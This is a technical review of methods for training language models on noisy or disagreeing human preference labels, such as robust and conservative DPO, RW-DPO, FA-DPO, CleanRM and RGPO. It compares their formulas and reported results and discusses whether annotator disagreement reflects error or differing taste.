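Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It also combines the losses for the two orders, but both weights are positive:

(1 − ε) L(Δ) + ε L(−Δ)

The conservative loss is a form of label smoothing, which replaces a definite label with a slightly uncertain one. At ε = 0.2, the model trains as if each recorded winner had an 80% chance of being the true one. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the conservative loss is an upper bound on the forward loss, but training with the two losses produces different models.

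In the example, the flips had already reduced 90% to 74%. Conservative DPO in effect applies the flip matrix to the labels a second time, so its target is 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 64%. Its benefit is that it limits the model's confidence when each comparison has only one label. With plain DPO, a flexible model can keep reducing the loss by making Δ ever larger, but with conservative DPO the loss is lowest at a probability of 80%.

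The contrast with robust DPO is clearest after some algebra. Because L(−Δ) = L(Δ) + Δ, at ε = 0.2 the two losses are

Conservative: L(Δ) + 0.2Δ

Robust: L(Δ) − Δ/3

Conservative DPO penalises a wide gap in the recorded direction, while robust DPO rewards it. The next table shows how fast each method's loss on a single label falls as Δ grows. A negative number means training on that label narrows the gap.

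| Model's probability for the recorded choice | Plain DPO | Forward | Robust (backward) | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.34 | −0.19 |

Once a model is fairly good, most flipped labels fall in the upper rows, where the model disagrees with the recorded label. The forward correction gives these labels almost no weight. It would do the same to a correct label that the model got badly wrong, so it needs to start from a reasonable model.

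Robust DPO pushes harder than plain DPO on every label, including the flipped ones, and relies on the correct labels to outweigh them. If the model gives the better reply a probability of 0.99, the average push is 0.8 × 0.34 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.01, the same as with plain DPO on clean labels. The pushes balance this way only across many similar comparisons. If a model can fit each comparison separately, nothing offsets the push from a flipped label, and L(Δ) − Δ/3 has no minimum. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues rule out this case in their theory by bounding the model's parameters.

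### Tests with one flip rate

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested robust DPO on film reviews. The language model GPT-2 Large completed the openings of reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The training set had 10,000 comparisons with a clear difference in sentiment, and they flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Plain DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99. The backward correction helped reward models too. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.94 with it, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.78 with neither.

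They also used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies without adding any flips, so the only noise was what the labels already contained. Since the flip rate was unknown, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and picked 0.1, which gave robust DPO its best accuracy. With Llama-2-7B, the win rate against the dataset's chosen replies rose by 51.2% with robust DPO, 45.8% with plain DPO and 39.2% with conservative DPO. Conservative DPO may have been at a disadvantage because it used the flip rate picked for robust DPO.

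In an October 2026 study, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu gave both methods the true flip rate. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by a language model. They flipped up to 30% of the labels at random and ran each setting three times. A separate reward model then judged the trained models' replies to 2,000 prompts against those of a model trained by plain DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50 means equally good.

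| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 |
| Robust DPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| Conservative DPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

Robust DPO recovers only part of the loss from flipped labels, as its theory predicts. By the rule in the earlier table, 19,852 labels with 30% flipped are equivalent to about 3,200 clean ones.

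The last line is Luo and colleagues' own method. It gives each comparison a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, and models the probability of the recorded label as

w σ(Δ) + (1 − w) σ(−Δ)

This is the forward correction with a separate flip rate, 1 − w, for each comparison. A weight w of 1 gives plain DPO, one half removes the comparison, and 0 reverses its label. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. The method starts from a plain DPO fit, then alternates between updating the weights and the model. With the settings here, a label that the model contradicts by two standard deviations has a weight of 0.66 after the first update.

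PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both beat training on clean labels. PLC-DPO is an earlier method that blends each label with its reversal according to the model's gap. Recovering the flipped labels can't fully explain these results, because PLC-DPO still scored 53.8 and RW-DPO 52.8 with no flips added. The methods may be correcting errors already present in UltraFeedback, or keeping the model from fitting single labels too closely. PLC-DPO's behaviour supports the second explanation, because it spread its correction evenly across flipped and unflipped labels yet did as well as RW-DPO, which put 26–51% of its correction on the flipped ones.

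RW-DPO found only 30–31% of the flips and wrongly flagged 11–13% of the clean labels. Luo and colleagues prove that some such errors are unavoidable when each comparison has only one label. If a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, and the true gap is known to be Δ, the best possible test errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|). For a comparison that people decide the same way 90% of the time, this error rate is 10%. Identifying every flip among 20,000 comparisons would require gaps of about 10, where people choose the better reply more than 99.99% of the time.

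### Flip rates that differ between comparisons

Using a single matrix for all comparisons gives wrong corrections when some comparisons are more ambiguous than others. Suppose half the comparisons are easy, with 5% of labels flipped, and half are hard, with 35% flipped. If people choose A 90% of the time before flipping in both groups, the records will show A in 86% of the easy comparisons and 62% of the hard ones. Correcting both groups for the average flip rate of 20% gives (0.86 − 0.2)/0.6 = 110% for the easy comparisons and (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6 = 70% for the hard ones. The first figure is an impossible probability, so training pushes the reward gaps for easy comparisons up without limit. The second is well below the true 90%.

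Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose FA-DPO in *When Human Preferences Flip*. For each comparison, a logistic flip model predicts the flip rate from the replies' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and the language model's current estimates of their rewards. The forward loss uses this predicted rate. If the rate exceeds one half, the label pushes the language model toward the reply marked as worse. After a warm-up period for the flip model, training alternates between the two models.

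To test the method, they injected flips that depended on the same kinds of features. They scored every comparison with a randomly initialised logistic model and flipped the labels of those that scored above a threshold. They let FA-DPO use only the replies' lengths, so that its flip model would not exactly match the real mechanism. The table gives results for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is how often the model ranks the better of two test replies higher, and the win rate compares its own replies with those of the model before preference training.

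| Method | Accuracy: none added | Accuracy: 20% flips | Accuracy: 40% flips | Win rate: none added | Win rate: 20% flips | Win rate: 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68.22 | 58.63 | 51.87 | 67.00 | 56.35 | 64.35 |
| Robust DPO | 70.13 | 61.70 | 47.67 | 65.60 | 54.85 | 57.80 |
| Conservative DPO | 67.20 | 59.00 | 53.93 | 66.65 | 66.05 | 67.05 |
| FA-DPO | 73.05 | 69.77 | 70.77 | 66.85 | 66.90 | 69.80 |

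When 40% of the labels were flipped, FA-DPO kept almost all its accuracy, while robust DPO did worse than chance. In this test, each label was either certain to be flipped or certain not to be, so whole groups of comparisons had only wrong labels. Assuming a 40% flip rate for those groups makes training push harder toward the wrong response.

Conservative DPO had higher win rates than robust DPO in all these tests on UltraFeedback, with or without added flips, which reverses the ranking in Luo and colleagues' study. On a second dataset, the order changed with the flip rate. The ranking therefore seems to depend on the data and on how the flips arise. The win rates are also hard to interpret, because plain DPO had a higher win rate with 40% flips than with 20%, even though its accuracy fell almost to chance.

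In the columns with no added flips, which test natural noise, FA-DPO improved accuracy by nearly 5 points over plain DPO but did not improve the win rate. Its large gains came when a logistic model generated the flips, and another logistic model is well suited to finding such flips.

FA-DPO's guarantees have a similar limit. Xu and colleagues prove that the language model converges to the right preferences given the correct flip rates, and that the flip model converges if the preferences are already right. In practice, the flip rates and preferences both start out wrong, and one label per comparison may not be enough to tell a high flip rate from inaccurate scores.

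### A few clean labels

Some verified labels can help to tell the two apart. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on ratings of single replies, such as a thumbs up or down, rather than on comparisons. It estimates two flip rates for each reply x. If x is good, μ(x) is the probability that it gets a bad rating, and if x is bad, ν(x) is the probability that it gets a good one.

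Their method first guesses the two rates and uses them to undo the noise. If r is 1 for a good rating and 0 for a bad one, the estimated clean rating is

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

It then compares these estimates with the clean ratings of similar replies and adjusts the rates until the two sets match as closely as possible. It measures the match with optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Here, the penalty for matching two ratings is larger if they differ or if the replies are dissimilar. Finally, it trains the reward model with the backward correction, using the estimated rates for each reply.

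This experiment again used injected noise, with flip rates that varied from reply to reply, and left 5% of the training ratings clean. The results below are R² values, the share of variation in the true ratings that the model explains. A negative value means the model predicts worse than always guessing the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
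| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One flip rate, backward correction | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate rates, forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Separate rates, backward correction (CleanRM) | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the improvement over a single rate came from using separate rates. CleanRM also had the highest R² among more than 20 methods, although several of the others had a lower mean absolute error.

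Here the backward correction did better than the forward one. Pan and colleagues attribute this to bias in the forward loss, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also call biased. They mean that its average value differs from the clean loss, which is true, but with the right flip rates and enough data, its minimum is still in the right place. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, where the preference model was correct, a likelihood that allows for a single flip rate, as the forward correction does, had slightly lower error than robust DPO (0.385 against 0.406). Neither result shows which correction is better for language models in general.

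### Leaving labels out

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses optimal transport, but without clean labels. Its method, SelectiveRM, matches recorded ratings to the reward model's predictions for similar replies. A rating matches poorly if it conflicts with those predictions. SelectiveRM has to match only a set fraction of the data, so it leaves out the ratings that match worst and trains on the rest. It worked best when this fraction was about one minus the flip rate, so the developer still needs a rough estimate of the noise.

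On data with deliberately flipped labels, SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. But it treats agreement with similar cases as a sign of correctness, so it would mistake a sincere but unusual preference for noise and miss an error that people make consistently on one kind of reply. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when noise mimics a real pattern.

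They also estimated the natural noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, software that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 6.1% of UltraFeedback, but 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP. The flags can't all be random flips. If 47.8% of SHP's labels had flipped, robust DPO would need about 500 times as many labels as with clean data. Many of the flagged labels are probably close calls or real differences of opinion. SelectiveRM's main tests used the three datasets with few flags, where the original labels could serve as the truth, so they don't show how well it would work on HH-RLHF and SHP, where natural noise seems most serious.

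### Random and systematic errors

Random flips at a single rate weaken every preference in the data but keep their order. Systematic flips, which depend on a feature of the replies, can change which reply the model prefers. Luo and colleagues simulated both kinds, using known true preference weights and flip rates of 10–40%. Their systematic flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The first two columns below measure the total error in the learned weights, relative to the size of the true weights. The other two measure only the angle between the learned and true weights, so they ignore whether the learned preferences are too weak or too strong.

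| Method | Total error: random flips | Total error: systematic flips | Angle: random flips | Angle: systematic flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.632 | 0.666 | 0.383 | 0.591 |
| Robust DPO | 0.406 | 0.556 | 0.383 | 0.592 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.526 | 0.378 | 0.566 |
| True labels | 0.162 | 0.167 | 0.150 | 0.153 |

Robust DPO reduced the total error in both cases by restoring the strength of the preferences, but it left the angle, and so their direction, almost unchanged. This matters less for random flips, because more labels would bring the direction closer to the truth, whereas with systematic flips they would only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong direction. Even RW-DPO, which can treat each comparison differently, closed only about 6% of the gap in angle between plain DPO and training on the true labels. It checks each label against a model trained on the same biased data,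 so labels that share the bias look correct.

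## Does modelling each annotator separately improve training?

When several people judge the same comparison, a developer can estimate a response matrix for each of them and trust some votes more than others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026) proposes Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which applies this approach to preference training.

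### From votes to a training weight

RGPO gives each annotator a three-by-three matrix, with one row and one column for each possible answer: "first reply better", "tie" and "second reply better". It estimates the matrices with the Dawid–Skene method and labels each comparison with the most probable underlying answer. If that answer is a tie, it drops the comparison.

RGPO then reduces each matrix to a reliability score, the average of its three diagonal entries. To weight a comparison, it ignores tie votes and gives each remaining annotator a share proportional to their score. Suppose three annotators with scores of 0.8 each prefer the first reply, and two with scores of 0.6 each prefer the second.

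Share for the first reply: 2.4 / (2.4 + 1.2) = 0.667

Entropy of the weighted vote: H = 0.918 bits

Consistency: s = 1 − H = 0.082

Training weight: ½ (tanh(s/λ) + 1) = 0.541

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input increases from 0, and λ is a scaling coefficient, set to 1 here and in the main experiments. RGPO multiplies the comparison's DPO loss by the training weight. A unanimous vote has s = 1 and a weight of 0.881, so the divided vote has 61% of the influence of a unanimous one. The weight is at least one half, even for an exactly even vote.

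This H is the entropy of several people's votes on one comparison, not row entropy, so it can be high even if each person would always vote the same way on that comparison.

H also differs from the uncertainty about the underlying answer. If we treat the scores as accuracies on a two-option question, with independent errors and even odds at the start, the 3-to-2 vote gives a 97% probability that the first reply is better, which leaves only 0.21 bits of uncertainty. If two annotators with scores of 0.6 agree and everyone else votes for a tie, H is zero and the comparison gets the full weight of 0.881, but the two votes raise the probability that their choice is right only to 69%. RGPO calculates such probabilities when it infers the labels, but it doesn't use them in the training weight.

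### Results

The experiments used two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons with four votes each, from 227 annotators (Zhang and colleagues' account of the dataset gives 189). HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons but doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used six vote positions instead. They treated the first-listed votes across all comparisons as one annotator's, the second-listed votes as another's, and so on.

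They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. SimPO needs no reference model, and IPO trains towards a fixed gap between the replies instead of an ever wider one. The table shows how many percentage points RGPO added to each method's win rate against a version of GPT-4. "Raw" and "length-adjusted" are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions. The length-adjusted rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long replies. Arena-Hard has 500 harder queries.

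| Data and method | Llama: raw | Llama: length-adjusted | Llama: Arena-Hard | Qwen: raw | Qwen: length-adjusted | Qwen: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 16.3 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 | −0.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 13.3 | 11.7 | 20.0 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
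| HelpSteer2, IPO | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results, 15 of them significantly, and 10 of those 15 were for SimPO. The four results that got worse were all for Qwen. Six of the seven gains above 7 points were for SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had left both models worse than before. Ordinary training cut Llama's raw win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, for example, and RGPO raised it only to 25.6%. The seventh was Qwen's gain of 16.3 points on MultiPref, where SimPO alone had already raised the raw win rate from 43.3% to 69.1%. The paper lists a single random seed, so it is hard to tell how many of the smaller gains would appear again in a second run.

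An ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, used Llama, DPO and MultiPref.

| Version | Raw | Length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Weights without estimated labels | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Estimated labels without weights | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

The estimated labels account for at least half of each gain, and the weights don't help without them. Other tests also suggest that strong weighting isn't necessary. With λ = 3, all the weights lie between 0.5 and 0.66, and the length-adjusted win rate was higher than with λ = 1 (39.1% against 38.3%), although the Arena-Hard score was lower. RGPO did no better than plain DPO when the weight was the consistency s itself, which is zero for an evenly split comparison.

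The labels changed mainly because RGPO found more ties. On MultiPref, the share of ties rose from 12% under a simple vote to 29% under RGPO, which removed another 1,753 comparisons from training. On HelpSteer2, it rose from 12% to 32%. The paper attributes a 19% cut in training time partly to less noise, but the training set was also 19% smaller.

RGPO's gains may come from modelling each annotator separately, or just from leaving out comparisons on which annotators disagree. As a check, the researchers removed votes that annotators had marked as unsure or as guesses. Training on the remaining votes scored 45.2% on Arena-Hard, about halfway between plain DPO and full RGPO, but this removed only 4% of the votes. A better check would drop the 1,753 most evenly split comparisons, chosen by counting votes without using the matrices.

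### What the reliability score leaves out

On MultiPref, most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8. The researchers traced most scores below 0.4 to annotators who had judged very few comparisons. For an annotator who is right 80% of the time, the standard error of the score is 0.16 with two answers in each row and 0.03 with 50, even when the underlying answers are known. RGPO's printed update has no pseudo-counts to stabilize these estimates. This probably does limited harm, since annotators with few votes affect few comparisons.

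Averaging the diagonal also discards the direction of the errors, and capturing that direction is the main reason to estimate a full matrix. Both annotators below have a score of 0.6.

| Underlying answer | Cautious annotator: first, tie, second | Careless annotator: first, tie, second |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0.6, 0.35, 0.05) | (0.6, 0.05, 0.35) |
| Tie | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
| Second | (0.05, 0.35, 0.6) | (0.35, 0.05, 0.6) |

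RGPO's weighted vote counts the cautious and careless annotators equally, although a vote for the first reply multiplies its odds against the second by 12 if it comes from the cautious annotator and by only 1.7 if it comes from the careless one. An annotator whose three rows are identical always scores one third, because the diagonal contains the three entries of a single row, which sum to 1. That annotator's votes carry no information, yet each one counts 42% as much as a vote from someone who scores 0.8.

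These losses affect only the training weights, because RGPO infers the labels from the full matrices. Difficulty affects both the weights and the labels, because Dawid–Skene can make a careful person with hard comparisons look careless. The paper's examples vary in difficulty. Four annotators agreed on the better explanation of a Sierpinski triangle, a geometric pattern, but split two to two on advice about keeping food warm.

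Camuffo and colleagues recommend GLAD, which estimates each item's difficulty, when some items are inherently harder than others. They recommend Dawid–Skene when annotators mistake one option for another more often than the reverse. Preference data probably has both problems.

Anyone reimplementing RGPO will also need to check the signs, because the paper defines +1 as a preference for response B but later selects response A when the inferred label is +1. Following both instructions would reverse every training pair. The paper also describes a vote as the absolute difference between two scores, which could never be negative. The reported gains suggest that these errors are in the text, not the code.

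### Positions that stand in for people

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, report that about 1,000 people annotated the dataset, so each position in RGPO's analysis mixes many people. Three annotators rated every reply on a five-point scale. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it. The fourth and fifth positions therefore exist mainly for contested comparisons. (Wang and colleagues describe at most five annotators per sample, so it is unclear where RGPO's sixth position comes from.)

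The RGPO paper argues that the positions still capture real differences in behaviour. The first three positions gave higher and less variable ratings, while the next two showed larger gaps between the two replies. But the recruitment rule could produce the same pattern, because the later positions saw different comparisons. The positions' reliability scores may therefore reflect the difficulty of the comparisons more than the annotators' skill.

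The HelpSteer2 results also weaken the case that separate matrices explain the gains. With DPO, RGPO improved the length-adjusted win rate slightly more on HelpSteer2, where it had no annotator identities, than on MultiPref, where it did. Shuffling the annotator identities in MultiPref and rerunning RGPO would test this explanation directly, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

### One number per annotator

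*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the matrix with a single number η for each annotator, the probability that their label is correct. The method is the forward correction with a separate flip rate, 1 − η, for each annotator. It checks each label against the language model's prediction instead of other annotators' votes, so it needs only one label per comparison.

Suppose the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.3. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, the probability that the label is correct is

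0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79

If the reliability is 0.6, the probability is 0.39, and training favours the other reply. The method then sets each person's reliability to the average of these probabilities over their labels, and repeats. This can go wrong if the model starts with poor preferences, because the method will then assign higher reliability to the people who share them.

On MultiPref, this version of DPO raised Llama's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%, compared with a rise from 35.6% to 38.3% for RGPO. The two studies trained their models differently, so their results are only roughly comparable, but they show no sign that a full matrix works better than one number.

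A separate reliability for each annotator may not even be necessary. On other datasets, which lacked annotator identities, Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as if one person had supplied them. Their method then gained 3.3 points for Llama and 7.0 for a second model, Mistral. On MultiPref, where they gave each annotator a separate reliability, the gains were 4.4 and 3.0. Doubting individual labels may therefore matter more than knowing who supplied them. However, the MultiPref gains were measured against plain DPO, so they don't show whether one shared reliability would have done as well.

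### Errors or different values?

All these methods treat disagreement with the inferred answer as a mistake. Suppose three annotators always prefer the shorter reply, two always prefer the longer one, and none of them makes errors. Starting from the majority vote, Dawid–Skene would estimate that the first three are always right and that the other two answer in reverse. Leaving ties aside, RGPO would give those two a reliability of zero, so every 3-to-2 split would count as unanimous and get the full training weight. Real tastes overlap more than this, so minority annotators would usually look careless instead of reversed.

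Zhang and colleagues studied disagreements in the same two datasets and concluded that most come from personal taste. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, not counting cases where everyone's preference was slight. They sorted a sample of these disagreements by cause, sometimes assigning more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
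|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |

The last line refers to the chatbot's mistakes, which some annotators may miss or consider less serious than others do. It doesn't measure how often annotators make mistakes.

This evidence is also limited because Zhang and colleagues identified the causes by reading the replies, and they agreed only moderately when they sorted the same cases independently. They could see that one reply was much longer, but not whether the person who chose it would choose it again. Having annotators repeat some comparisons would help distinguish preferences from mistakes.

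The RGPO paper replies that its latent preference is a "statistical estimator" and does not force a single objectively correct answer. That is a reasonable account of what the number means, but in training RGPO still picks one winner and rates people as less reliable when they disagree with the inferred answer. A developer who releases one model does have to combine people's preferences somehow. A majority vote also picks one winner, and it gives a 3-to-2 split the same weight as a unanimous vote, whereas RGPO usually gives the split less weight or drops it as a tie.

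The benchmark results can't settle the dispute, because the judge is a language model that also tends to pick one winner. When Zhang and colleagues tested Arena-Hard's judging instructions on MultiPref, the judge named a winner in 74% of the comparisons on which people disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. A higher win rate therefore doesn't show that a model handles differences in taste well.

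Zhang and colleagues instead propose a reward model that predicts both the average score for each reply and how much people's scores vary. It chose the preferred reply about as accurately as an ordinary reward model and was better at detecting divisive comparisons. Given one divisive comparison and one on which people agreed, it correctly identified the divisive one 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, while ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance. A developer could use these predictions to handle divisive comparisons separately, without deciding which annotators are wrong.

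### When nobody else judges the comparison

Chatbot users sometimes choose between two replies to their own question. They know best what they wanted, but nobody else votes on the same pair, so Dawid–Skene has nothing to compare. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two replies with different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's reply more often than a user who clicks at random. Their model is

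probability of choosing the stronger model = ½ + η (μ − ½)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user should choose the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user with attentiveness 0.2 should choose it about 27 times in 50.

The choices alone can't determine both attentiveness and μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons judged by experts. They then use expectation–maximisation to estimate how attentiveness varies among users, and keep only the most attentive users' labels.

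The test used 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. When a user paid attention, a reward model made the choice, and otherwise the choice was random. The table gives the win rate of a model trained with DPO over the same model before training. "Filtered" means keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, and the last column uses their true attentiveness instead.

| μ | All users | Filtered | Filtered by true attentiveness |
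|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the models are equally good, attentive and random users choose each one equally often, so the filter has nothing to work with.

Filtering users works here because the simulated users all choose according to the same reward model and differ only in attention. Real users may also differ in taste. Someone who likes short replies might choose the weaker model 80% of the time because it writes less. The formula can't represent this, since with μ above one half it never predicts that a user will choose the weaker model more than half the time. It would give this user an attentiveness near zero, and the filter would remove their labels even though the labels are consistent.
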